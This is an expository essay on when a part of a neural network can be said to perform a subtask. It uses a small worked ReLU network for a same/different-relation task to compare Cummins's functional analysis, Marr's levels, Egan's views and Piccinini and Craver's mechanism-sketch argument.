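# When a part of a neural network can be said to perform a subtask: functional and mechanistic explanation

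## The question, with a small worked network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure has chosen. Nobody designs the steps by which it turns its input into its output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. Its explanations usually assign different tasks to different parts of a network. For example, one part of an image classifier might be said to detect curves, and one part of a language model to copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Such a claim is a *functional reading*, which assigns a *subtask* to a *unit*. A subtask is a smaller problem whose solution contributes to solving the network's whole task, and a unit is any part of the network, small or large.

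Interpretability researchers have become good at producing functional readings but are less sure what justifies one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that better tools have made the gap between seeing a feature and understanding a computation "larger and more subtle", and that the field still lacks a general method for inferring mechanisms from results. A network small enough to compute by hand shows the gap well, but explaining the example requires some vocabulary first.

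### The parts of a network

A *neuron* takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Weights don't change after training, but activations vary with the input. The function is often ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

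Most language models are transformers, which also contain *attention heads*. A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head computes how relevant each token is to the others and moves information between their positions accordingly. A layer usually contains many heads.

At any moment, the activations of a layer's n neurons are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines the "features" that researchers look for as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. One reason to look at directions is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention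 heads do this too.

Four more terms cover what researchers do with these parts.

- A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, it does not explain how the network uses it.
- An *ablation* removes a unit's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average.
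- An *interchange intervention*, or activation patching, gives a unit the activation it would have had on a different input and lets the rest of the network run on from there.
- A *circuit* is a set of units and connections that together carry out one behaviour of the network.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied probes and ablations to a transformer that classifies the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, and identified six of its sixteen attention heads as the classification circuit. The choice of ablation can matter a good deal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of circuits in five small language models, replacing the activations outside a proposed circuit with zeros reduced the larger models to near-chance performance, while replacing them with averages left those models partly working.

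### A network that compares two pairs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a network for the following task. The input is four binary digits, split into two pairs. The right answer is "same relation" if the digits match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "different relation" otherwise. So the answer for (1,0,0,1) is "same relation", because the digits differ in both pairs, and the answer for (1,0,1,1) is "different relation", because they differ only in the first.

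The task comes from psychology, where researchers have used versions of it to test abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success.

The network has four inputs (x₁ to x₄), a first hidden layer of four neurons (H₁ to H₄), a second hidden layer of four neurons (K₁ to K₄) and one output, y. A y of 0 means "same", and a y above 0 means "different". The left-hand column below shows the entire network, and the other two columns show it running on the two examples.

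| Neuron | on (1,0,0,1) | on (1,0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0 |
| H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) | 0 | 0 |
| H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃) | 1 | 0 |
| K₁ = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄) | 0 | 1 |
| K₂ = max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂) | 0 | 0 |
| K₃ = max(0, H₁ + H₂) | 1 | 1 |
| K₄ = max(0, H₃ + H₄) | 1 | 0 |
| y = max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄) | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | max(0, 1 − 0.99) = 0.01 |
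| Answer | same | different |

We can check the other fourteen inputs together. H₁ + H₂ is the gap between x₁ and x₂, which on binary inputs is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs. H₃ + H₄ is the same gap for the second pair, and K₁ + K₂ is the difference between the two gaps. If both pairs match, everything is 0, including y. If both differ, the gaps cancel in K₁ and K₂, the last two terms bring the total to −1.98, and ReLU turns that into 0. If only one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. So the network is right on all sixteen inputs.

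The minus signs on the last two weights are essential. With +0.99 instead, (1,0,0,1) would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. The exact size matters much less, since any weight above −1 and up to 0 gives the same sixteen answers on binary inputs. A weight of 0 amounts to removing K₃ and K₄, which raises the question of why the network includes them.

The network's origin explains this. It simplifies a network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) built by hand in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* for a version of the task with shapes, where each shape is a pair of real numbers and two mismatches can differ in size. Mismatches in the small network can also differ in size if it receives numbers other than 0 and 1. On (2,0,1,0) both pairs differ, but the gaps are 2 and 1, so K₁ + K₂ is 1. Without K₃ and K₄ the network would answer "different". With them the total is 1 −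 2.97, so y is 0 and the answer is correct. This method fails only if one gap is non-zero but less than 1/199 of the other. Whether K₃ and K₄ contribute to the task therefore depends on which inputs belong to the task, and that can't be determined from the weights or the sixteen binary cases.

### Three descriptions of the same two neurons

One way to describe H₁ and H₂ is by their arithmetic. H₁ computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and each sends its activation to K₁, K₂ and K₃ with weights 1, −1 and 1. This describes their behaviour completely.

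Another description is the record of how they respond.

| First pair | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ | Does the pair match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

A record like this is the first half of an *input–output profile*. The second half is what the neurons' activity changes. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that a description of a component's role cover both what makes it activate and what effects follow.

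The third description, that these two neurons check whether the first pair matches, is the functional one. Geiger and colleagues arrive at it by comparing the network with a simple three-step algorithm. The algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, then whether those two results are the same. They assign the first step to H₁ and H₂ together, counting the result as "match" when the two activations are equal, and the second step to H₃ and H₄ in the same way. The third step's result is the output, which counts as "same" when y is 0 or less. K₁ to K₄ correspond to no result in the algorithm. Their case for this assignment rests on what happens under interventions as well as on the table. The philosopher Robert Cummins called breaking a capacity of the whole into simpler capacities "functional analysis."

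The two neurons perform the subtask together, and neither performs it alone. H₁ is above zero only when the first digit is larger than the second. It is 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), where the digits match, but also on (0,1), where they don't, so an activation of 0 in H₁ doesn't show whether the digits match. H₂ has the same limitation because it is above zero only when the second digit is larger. Both activations are therefore needed to distinguish matching pairs from the others. Someone who studied only H₁ would correctly label it a "first larger than second" detector and might never discover the matching subtask.

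The downstream wiring fits this. H₁ and H₂ have identical outgoing weights, so the later neurons receive only their sum, which is the same whichever digit is larger. The network computes which digit is larger and then discards that information. Labelling the neurons only "larger than" would describe each one accurately but omit what the rest of the network gets from them.

The formulas don't settle the reading. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an earlier version of the paper with the shapes, uses the same two formulas in a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It gives the two neurons a different reading, merging them into a single variable that records whether the first number is at least as large as the second. Even in that network, the output neuron adds the two activations, so "how far apart are the numbers?" also looks like a reasonable description of the pair.

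### Marr's levels

The usual vocabulary for sorting such descriptions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents input and output and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical realisation. Marr's example is a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is the right operation because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods, and expect returning an item to cancel its price. At the algorithmic level, it might use Arabic numerals, start with the least significant digits and carry. The implementation might use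 wheels or transistors, and a child may carry out the same algorithm with a pencil. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with many options at each, and considered the computational level critical. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

The scheme carries over to language models fairly directly. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give one sample claim for each level: the model can complete grammatical sentences; it does so by finding the subject, working out whether it is singular or plural, and then choosing the verb form; and a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, add that one aspect of these systems is already well understood at the top level, because people choose the training objective.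 Knowing the objective can help explain a model's errors. They report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. A model trained to predict text would be likely to have trouble with rarer answers, and it is hard to see how anyone would have guessed this from a list of weights.

In the worked network, the top level is the comparison of the two relations, the middle level is the three-step algorithm, and the bottom level is the left-hand column of the first table. (Strictly, that column is still mathematics that runs on a chip, but interpretability researchers generally treat neurons and weights as the implementation.) The functional reading of H₁ and H₂ spans the lower two levels because it assigns a step of an algorithm to particular neurons. It can therefore be wrong in two ways. The network might run the algorithm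 but carry out that step somewhere else, or it might not run that algorithm at all. The second is a real possibility even for a task this small. On binary inputs, the two pairs show the same relation exactly when the number of 1s among the four digits is even. A network that counted the 1s and checked for an even total would give the same sixteen answers without any part needing to check whether the first pair matches.

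What does the functional reading add? The arithmetic already determines every activation and answer for any input, binary or not, so someone who had it could predict the network perfectly without using the word "match". The reading may be only a convenient summary for people who cannot hold many formulas in mind, though that would still be useful for a network with billions of weights. Or it may convey something the arithmetic leaves out, such as what would count as a mistake by H₁ and H₂, or why two neurons belong together as one part.

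What would make the reading true? The answer seems settled for H₁ and H₂, perhaps because people designed the weights to carry out the three steps. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network in this way. When a network is trained on the version of the task with shapes, looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the three-step algorithm, according to *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Other candidates for what makes the reading true include the table of responses, a successful probe, the effect of an ablation and the history of training.

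## The view that functional analysis is its own kind of explanation

According to one long-standing view, functional analysis is a separate style of explanation, so a functional reading of a unit adds something that its arithmetic doesn't. The arithmetic of H₁ and H₂ explains why those two neurons have the activations they do, while the claim that they check whether the first pair matches helps explain how the whole network compares two pairs. Cummins (1975) gave the classic statement of this view in *Functional Analysis*, using examples mostly from biology.

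### Two assumptions that Cummins rejected

Philosophers of the time usually assumed that scientists name a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. They also usually assumed that a thing performs its function by having effects that contribute to some activity or condition of a larger system. Together, these assumptions imply that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood.

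The first assumption is questionable because something else could have done the same job. Carl Hempel had already conceded that we can't deduce the presence of a heart from circulation, since an artificial pump would also keep the blood moving. Ernest Nagel tried to rescue the deduction by treating the part as necessary. Cummins replies that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, even though he could do without it as long as the right one works. Similarly, a duplicate unit in a neural network may still have its function even if removing it changes nothing.

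Even a successful deduction wouldn't explain why the heart is there. We can work out a building's height from its shadow, but the shadow isn't why the building is that tall. A function does explain why something is there when a person put it there for that purpose, as with the pointer on a sundial. But suppose a stone fell by chance onto a mosaic in an ancient ruin, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Casting a shadow is now the stone's function, but it doesn't explain why the stone is there. Cummins thought the same was true of traits shaped by natural selection. Philosophers who tie functions to history disagree.

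The second assumption requires a rule for deciding which effects count as functions, because a heart also makes sounds, and that isn't considered its function. Hempel's rule was that the effect must help keep the organism in "proper working order". But being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, so the rule is circular. Substituting health for working order doesn't work either, because adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not one of its functions. A rule based on contribution to the survival of the species works better, and Cummins grants that it fits much of what biologists say. But if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive as a species, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly.

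### A function as a role in an analysis

What people really explain by citing functions, Cummins argues, is what the containing system can do. (Some psychologists use "functional" for explanations by purpose. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, give the example of a fawn that has white spots to hide from predators. Cummins means something different.)

Cummins distinguishes two ways of explaining a capacity. One is to bring it under a general law. For example, Archimedes' principle explains why some objects rise when released under water. The water pushes up on them with more force than their weight. The same law applies to every submerged object, including those that sink. The other way is to break the capacity down into simpler ones and show how they combine. A factory line can produce a car because each worker or machine can do one small task, and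 doing those tasks in a certain order yields a car. He calls the organisation of the tasks a "program", by which he means anything one could write as a flow chart.

His definition of a function follows from the second strategy. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of some capacity of s, when two conditions hold:

- x is capable of doing F in s;
- A appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of s, partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F.

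In the worked network, x is H₁ and H₂ together, F is checking whether the first pair matches, the capacity is comparing the two relations, and A is the three-step algorithm. Because a function is "relative to an analysis", a worker who fits brakes has a function in producing cars but perhaps none in producing the engines that the same factory sells separately.

Cummins applied this account to the mind in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983). He later restated it in *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"* (2000), where he warns against confusing the analysis of a capacity with the analysis of the system that has it. His own capacity to multiply 27 by 32 breaks down into capacities to multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and so on. As far as anyone knows, these are capacities of the whole person, not of parts of his brain. So a language model could carry out a calculation in certain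 steps without having a separate unit for each step. A functional reading claims both that the analysis is right and that a particular unit performs one of the steps.

### Computing under an interpretation

The steps of an algorithm have results such as "match" or "5", while a machine only has physical states. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, explains the connection with an adding machine. Pressing its buttons causes it to display something, and we can describe this as a function g from button presses to displays. To say that the machine adds, we also need an interpretation I, which assigns numbers to button presses and displays. The machine adds if

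g(x) = y exactly when +(I(x)) = I(y).

For the machine to add, pressing buttons that we interpret as 2 and 3 must lead to a display that we interpret as 5. The labels on the buttons don't settle the interpretation, because the machine would still be adding if someone had mislabelled them or crossed the wires of the display. We would just have to work out which state stood for which number.

Cummins holds that computing a function takes more than behaving in line with it. A mousetrap snaps shut when tripped, but it doesn't compute anything. A system computes when it runs a program, and it runs a program when the arrows of the flow chart correspond to causes in the system, so that completing one step brings about the next. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir doubts that computing requires steps. He describes a box with three compartments at different temperatures. Removing both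 barriers at once averages the temperatures in one step, while removing them one after the other takes two, and it would be odd if only the second procedure were a computation. He seems right about the word "compute", but steps still matter for functional analysis because they distinguish one analysis of a capacity from another.

### What two networks can share

Someone might accept all this and still think that the weights would give the same explanation in more detail. The best-known argument against this is in Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), which attacks the idea that every science must reduce to physics. Reduction in Fodor's strict sense requires each kind of thing that a science has laws about to correspond, by law, to one kind of thing in physics.

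Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Fodor grants that each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or" whose items have nothing interesting in common physically. An economist limited to the vocabulary of physics could describe each exchange but couldn't state the law. Fodor suspects that psychology relates to neurology in the same way, because different neural structures may do the same psychological job in different people, or in one person at different times.

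A second network for the comparison task shows how this could apply to weights. It replaces H₁ and H₂ with

G₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and G₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and has G₃ and G₄ for the second pair in the same way. (The −1 is a constant that the neuron adds to its total, as neurons in most networks do.) The next layer takes in G₁ − 2G₂ and G₃ − 2G₄, and the network answers "same" if these are equal.

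| First pair | H₁, H₂ | H₁ + H₂ | G₁, G₂ | G₁ − 2G₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Neither G₁ nor G₂ responds like H₁ or H₂. G₁ counts the 1s in the pair and G₂ detects two 1s. But each pair of neurons gives the next layer the same information, and on binary digits both networks fit the three-step algorithm. (We could equally say that G₁ and G₂ check whether the number of 1s is odd. For two binary digits this is the same question as whether they differ.)

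There are infinitely many other such networks. For instance, doubling the incoming weights of H₁ and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. The obvious thing all these lists of weights have in common is that they make some early neurons signal to the later ones whether the first pair matches, which is the functional description again. From this description, we can also predict that in both networks, if the first pair matches and we give its neurons the activations they would have had on a mismatch, the answer will flip.

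Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises Fodor's inference from multiple realisation to the failure of reductionism. Sober takes reductionism to include the claim that physics can explain every individual event that the other sciences can. A similar claim seems right for the networks, since each network's weights explain every answer it gives. So Fodor's argument is better as a defence of the generalisation than as a limit on what weights can explain.

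A different worry is that the generalisations aren't worth much. Lawrence Shapiro argued that if the things in a functional category really work differently, the only truths about all of them will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Colin Klein pointed out that almost nothing metallurgists know about brittle steel applies to brittle glass. Likewise, the role carries over from one network to the other, but most details of how it works don't. A researcher who learned that both H₁ and H₂ are inactive on (1,1) would be wrong to expect the same of G₁ and G₂.

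### Explaining by naming the function

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, defends the use of mathematical functions in explanation in response to Shapiro and Klein. She argues that it is interesting to learn that a pocket calculator and a brain both add, even though they probably do so in quite different ways, because this lets us predict what they will do for an enormous range of inputs.

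This is part of Egan's larger claim that we can explain a capacity by naming the mathematical function a system computes and showing how computing it, in the system's normal surroundings, amounts to exercising the capacity. Her main example is how people keep their eyes still. Between rapid eye movements, people can hold their gaze at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain must be storing the position. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about eye velocity and adds each one to a running total. Summing velocity over time gives position, so the network is an integrator. Egan thinks that knowing this lets us make sense of what might otherwise look like a jumble of inputs and outputs, because we already understand integration from elsewhere.

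Egan says this differs from Cummins's functional analysis, although such an analysis can include function-theoretic descriptions of the kind she has in mind. Cummins breaks a capacity down, while Egan names a function and doesn't need to assign anything to the system's parts. In the eye-position network there would be little to assign, because the position is represented only by the state of the whole network and not by any single unit or smaller group of units.

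A third network adds all four digits to get N, has four hidden neurons max(0, N), max(0, N − 1), max(0, N − 2) and max(0, N − 3), and combines them with weights 1, −2, 2 and −2. The output is 0 when N is even and 1 when N is odd, so the network gives the same sixteen answers as the other two. Since Egan treats a function as a mapping from inputs to outputs, all three networks compute the same function on binary digits. Cummins's approach distinguishes between them. N is 2 for both (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), so each hidden neuron in the third network has the same activation on both inputs. The first pair matches only in (1,1,0,0), so no hidden neuron or group of them can be checking whether it matches.

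Naming a function may only restate what needs explaining. Cummins is wary of such "explanations", like that of the doctors in Molière who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Egan's reply to a similar charge is that the planets fit Kepler's laws without computing them, whereas the integrator holds the eyes still *by* integrating, so the function we cite is different from the capacity we want to explain. This reply works well for the eyes but less well for the whole comparison network, where the function is more or less the task itself. It works better for a part of that network. Knowing that H₁ + H₂ is the gap between x₁ and x₂ explains why the sum is 0 for matching digits and lets us predict it for digits other than 0 and 1.

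Egan's account also bears on what would count as a mistake by H₁ and H₂. Suppose damage leaves H₂ stuck at 0, so that the pair responds to (0,1) as if the digits matched. A complete physical description would cover the damaged network as well as it covered the original, and it would not classify anything as an error. For Egan, we can call the response a mistake only when we map the physical states to a function that the system is supposed to compute.

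But more than one mapping may be available. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if either input is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR, and if low means "true", the same gate computes AND. He imagines two ways of connecting it to sensors and a mechanical arm, where OR explains the arm's movements in one setup and AND explains them in the other. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes, and that Egan, who wants to keep such contents out of computational theory proper, still needs to explain what else could determine it. Researchers who name the function of a unit inside a network likewise need to explain what makes that function, rather than another, the one it computes.

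### Whether roles come too cheaply

The most common complaint about Cummins's definition is that it allows almost any effect to count as a function. The definition makes functions relative to an analysis of some capacity, and the complaint is that it doesn't rule out trivial capacities. A heart could then have the function of making the circulatory system audible, and an appendix could have the function of making its owner vulnerable to appendicitis.

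Cummins raises a detailed objection to his own account. Every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together the parts produce a "circulatory noise". The heart supplies the throb, and its ability to beat at different rates explains why the noise can vary in tempo. This explanation is true and has the form of a functional analysis, which raises the question of whether the heart has the function of making a throbbing sound.

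His reply is that an analysis is worth more

- the less sophisticated the simpler capacities are than the one they explain,
- the more they differ from it in kind, and
- the more complex the organisation that connects them.

The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all three because it explains a sound as a combination of other sounds. At the other extreme, computer scientists can explain how a machine solves logic problems by breaking the task down into storing ones and zeros. The parts do nothing that resembles logic, and nearly all of the explanation lies in the program. This is also why Cummins finds it plausible that a person and a machine could solve a problem in substantially the same way, but not that a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in the same way. He admits that the difference between good and pointless analyses is "a case of more-or-less".

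Cummins's example of circulatory noise has an easy equivalent in neural networks. H₁ contributes its own activation to the sum of all the activations in the first worked network, so someone could say that H₁ has the function of raising the network's total activity. By Cummins's standards this analysis is nearly worthless, since the parts do the same sort of thing as the whole and the organisation is just addition. The three-step algorithm is somewhat better. It explains a comparison of relations by comparisons of digits, which are simpler but still comparisons. The difference between the task and the operations that explain it grows when we explain the digit comparisons in turn by subtraction and the replacement of negative numbers with zero.

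The reply deals reasonably well with silly roles, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two serious analyses, which interpretability researchers need to do far more often. Counting the 1s and checking for an even total also gets the right answer through an organised set of simpler operations. The three standards measure how interesting an analysis would be if it were true of the network, but the network might still work as the other analysis describes.

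Cummins partly addresses this in his later paper with an example of two machines that multiply. One uses the method children learn at school and the other uses repeated addition. They give the same answers, but repeated addition takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the time the school method takes depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. Side effects like these are evidence about which program a system is running. The networks here have no such difference in timing, because each always runs through the same layers, but they do differ on unusual inputs. On (½, 0, ½, 0), the two networks that check each pair answer "same", and the one that adds up all the digits gets N = 1 and answers "different".

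Such evidence needs care. The two networks share an analysis on binary digits, but they disagree on (2, 1, 1, 0). The gap in each pair is 1, so the first network answers "same", while the second compares −1 with 1 and answers "different". A difference in side effects may come from a different algorithm or only from a different way of carrying out one of its steps, and we have to look at the parts to tell which. Cummins takes a similar view, holding that an analysis must eventually reach capacities that we can explain by examining the system itself, and that otherwise we have no reason to believe it describes how that system does the task. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver go further and argue that a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism.

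## The view that a functional description is an incomplete mechanistic one

In 2011, Piccinini and Craver argued against the view that psychologists and neuroscientists give different kinds of explanation, with psychologists analysing capacities in Cummins's way and neuroscientists describing mechanisms in the brain. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini summarised their thesis that functional analyses are "just elliptical mechanistic explanations" and that psychologists describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists do. If this is right, the claim that H₁ and H₂ check whether the first pair matches is an unfinished account of how the network works, and adding the missing details would finish it. This is an odd conclusion, because we already have all the details of the network.

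### What a mechanism is

In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) takes a mechanism to be a collection of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, such as hearts, kidneys and valves, and the activities are what the parts do, such as pumping and filtering. The organisation is partly spatial, since the heart has to sit between the right vessels and be the right size for them, and partly temporal, since blood has to pass through the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body. Cummins had said only that one could write the organisation as a flow chart, which Craver thinks is too vague to separate interesting analyses from trivial ones.

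To sharpen it, he borrows some tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt for when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. The volume of a glass of gin passes these tests, because it stays the same if we stir the gin or divide it up and pour it back together, and adding more gin only increases it. The circulatory system fails them, because a kidney can't do the heart's job and most rearrangements would be fatal.

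We can try this on the worked network. If H₁ and H₂ trade places, so that each sends its activation along the other's connections, nothing changes, because their outgoing weights are identical. If H₂ and H₃ trade places, the network gets two of the sixteen inputs wrong, giving y = 0.02 instead of 0 on (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). So performing the task depends on which neurons the wiring groups together, whereas the total activity of the first hidden layer stays the same whichever neurons trade places. This is a better reason than any Cummins gave for dismissing the idea that H₁ has the function of raising that total.

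### Three descriptions of one part

Craver distinguishes three ways of describing what a part does. An isolated description stops at the part's boundary, a contextual one describes the part's place in a larger mechanism, and a constitutive one describes its inner workings.

| Description | The heart | H₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | contracts | outputs the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or 0 if it doesn't |
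| Contextual | circulates the blood, given suitable vessels | with H₂, gives later neurons the gap between x₁ and x₂ |
| Constitutive | its muscles contract in an organised way | multiplies its inputs by 1 and −1, adds them and turns negative totals into 0 |

Someone can know what a part does in isolation without knowing its role in the larger system. For example, we might know that spark plugs make sparks but not what the sparks do in an engine. Craver notes that Cummins's definition is ambiguous because a part's "function" could be either the isolated capacity or the role that makes the capacity worth picking out. Labels in interpretability have the same ambiguity. "First larger than second", for instance, describes H₁ only in isolation.

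Contextual descriptions depend on which larger mechanism we care about. The heart's noises contribute nothing to circulation, but they have a role in diagnosis, where a doctor listens to them. Craver accepts this and doesn't require the larger mechanism to be good for anything, since diseases have mechanisms too. On his view a part's function is just what it contributes, but he can still call a part broken. We can identify a failed kidney by its position, shape and connections, then compare it with how kidneys generally work or with how we would prefer it to work.

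That answer covers a copy of the worked network in which H₂ has become stuck at 0, because the other copies provide the comparison. It helps less with a network that came out of training with H₂ already stuck. Such a network has no copies with a working H₂, so the standard would have to come from what somebody wanted the network to do.

### The argument step by step

Piccinini and Craver apply the term "functional analysis" to several things, including breaking a capacity into simpler capacities and dividing a system into parts identified only by what they do. The second kind usually appears as a diagram of boxes and arrows, so they call it "boxology".

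1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. A simpler capacity helps to explain the whole one only if specific parts of the system, or specific configurations of parts, have it. Otherwise the analysis is an arbitrary way of dividing the capacity up.
3. So a functional analysis describes some features of a mechanism, namely its activities and their order, and leaves out what the parts are like.
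4. A description of a mechanism with gaps like these is a "mechanism sketch", which is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.
5. Therefore psychologists' explanations are incomplete mechanistic explanations, and filling in the parts would complete them.

Step 2 connects the analysis to the parts. The analysis restricts what parts there can be, and facts about the parts can refute it. For example, in the network that adds up all four digits, no hidden neurons can be checking the first pair, so the three-step algorithm does not correctly describe that network.

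Cummins would resist step 2 as a general rule, because he thinks the steps he takes when multiplying are capacities of the whole person. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, which is otherwise sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver, makes a similar point and limits the thesis to boxologies. Breaking down a capacity assigns the resulting capacities to the whole system, while a mechanistic explanation assigns capacities to the system's parts, so these look like different kinds of explanation. The limit hardly matters for functional readings of networks, because they name particular units and so are already boxologies.

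Step 4 is harder to defend, because a description can omit details without being incomplete. In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis (2013) notes that scientists who build models often have to give up precision to gain generality. He then asks whether generality is one of the aims of mechanistic explanation, and Piccinini and Craver would have to give up part of their view on either answer. If it is, a functional analysis that omits the parts to cover more systems may be perfectly good as it stands. If it isn't, functional analysis has a different aim and so isn't a kind of mechanistic explanation.

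For example, "Some early neurons signal whether the first pair matches" is true of both networks that check each pair separately. Adding the weights of H₁ and H₂ would make the description more complete for the first network but false for the second. That wouldn't improve it for a researcher interested in what the two networks have in common.

Piccinini and Craver accept that different structures can play the same role. In his later book, *Neurocognitive Mechanisms Explaining Biological Cognition*, Piccinini requires an explanation to identify only the levels of organisation relevant to producing the phenomenon. This demand is more reasonable, but it weakens the thesis. If an explanation may leave out irrelevant detail, we can't call a functional description a sketch just because it doesn't mention the parts; we also have to know whether the missing detail is relevant.

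Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, goes further than Barberis. He argues that psychologists use various techniques to abstract from the real system when they build models, so the divisions in a good model may not match those in the mechanism. He thinks such models can still meet the standards for good explanations. If so, step 2 is false, because a model could explain a capacity even if no parts of the mechanism corresponded to the model's boxes.

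Weiskopf has to say what distinguishes a model like this from one that merely predicts well. A reader of Piccinini's blog post cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The reader put its accuracy at around 90% and thought such accuracy would be a striking accident if the account explained nothing. The accuracy is some evidence that the account explains something, and better evidence than final answers alone would give, since the account also covers the stages people go through. But the three networks for the comparison task agree on all sixteen answers and work in at least two different ways, so accuracy about answers can't be enough.

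### A question that a functional fact answers

The critics' best example comes from research on memory. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed eight students a series of one to six digits, waited two seconds, then showed them a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it hadn't. They were almost always right, so the interesting measurement was their response time. Each extra digit in the series added about 38 milliseconds, which suggests they were comparing the test digit with the remembered ones one at a time.

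Sternberg concluded that people go through the entire series of digits in memory even after they have found a match. If they stopped at the match, a "yes" would take (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average for a series of s digits, while a "no" would take s. The time for a "yes" would then rise half as steeply as the time for a "no", a difference of about 19 milliseconds per digit. For series of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by only 3 milliseconds per digit, well within the margin of error, and in a second experiment they differed by less than 2.

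In *Mechanism or Bust?*, Shapiro (2017) uses this research against Piccinini and Craver. The time for a "yes" rises as steeply as the time for a "no" because people check every digit before they respond. This explanation doesn't mention any part of the brain, and it's hard to see how mentioning one would explain the equal rise any better.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Shapiro about this case and tries to work out how much of the argument still holds. Sternberg's question is contrastive because it asks why one thing happened rather than another. Such questions often have narrow answers, which may be purely functional. Rumana also gives up applying the argument to explanations of general types of behaviour, because different structures may produce the same type. Rumana keeps the argument only for full explanations of single events. Such an explanation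 includes everything that made a difference to the event, so leaving out the parts makes it incomplete.

In the worked network, the answer on (1,0,1,1) is "different" rather than "same" because the check of the first pair detected a mismatch and the check of the second didn't. To explain why y is exactly 0.01, we need the weights, since 0.01 is 1 − 0.99. Interpretability researchers look for both sorts of explanation, but their questions about behaviour mostly call for the first.

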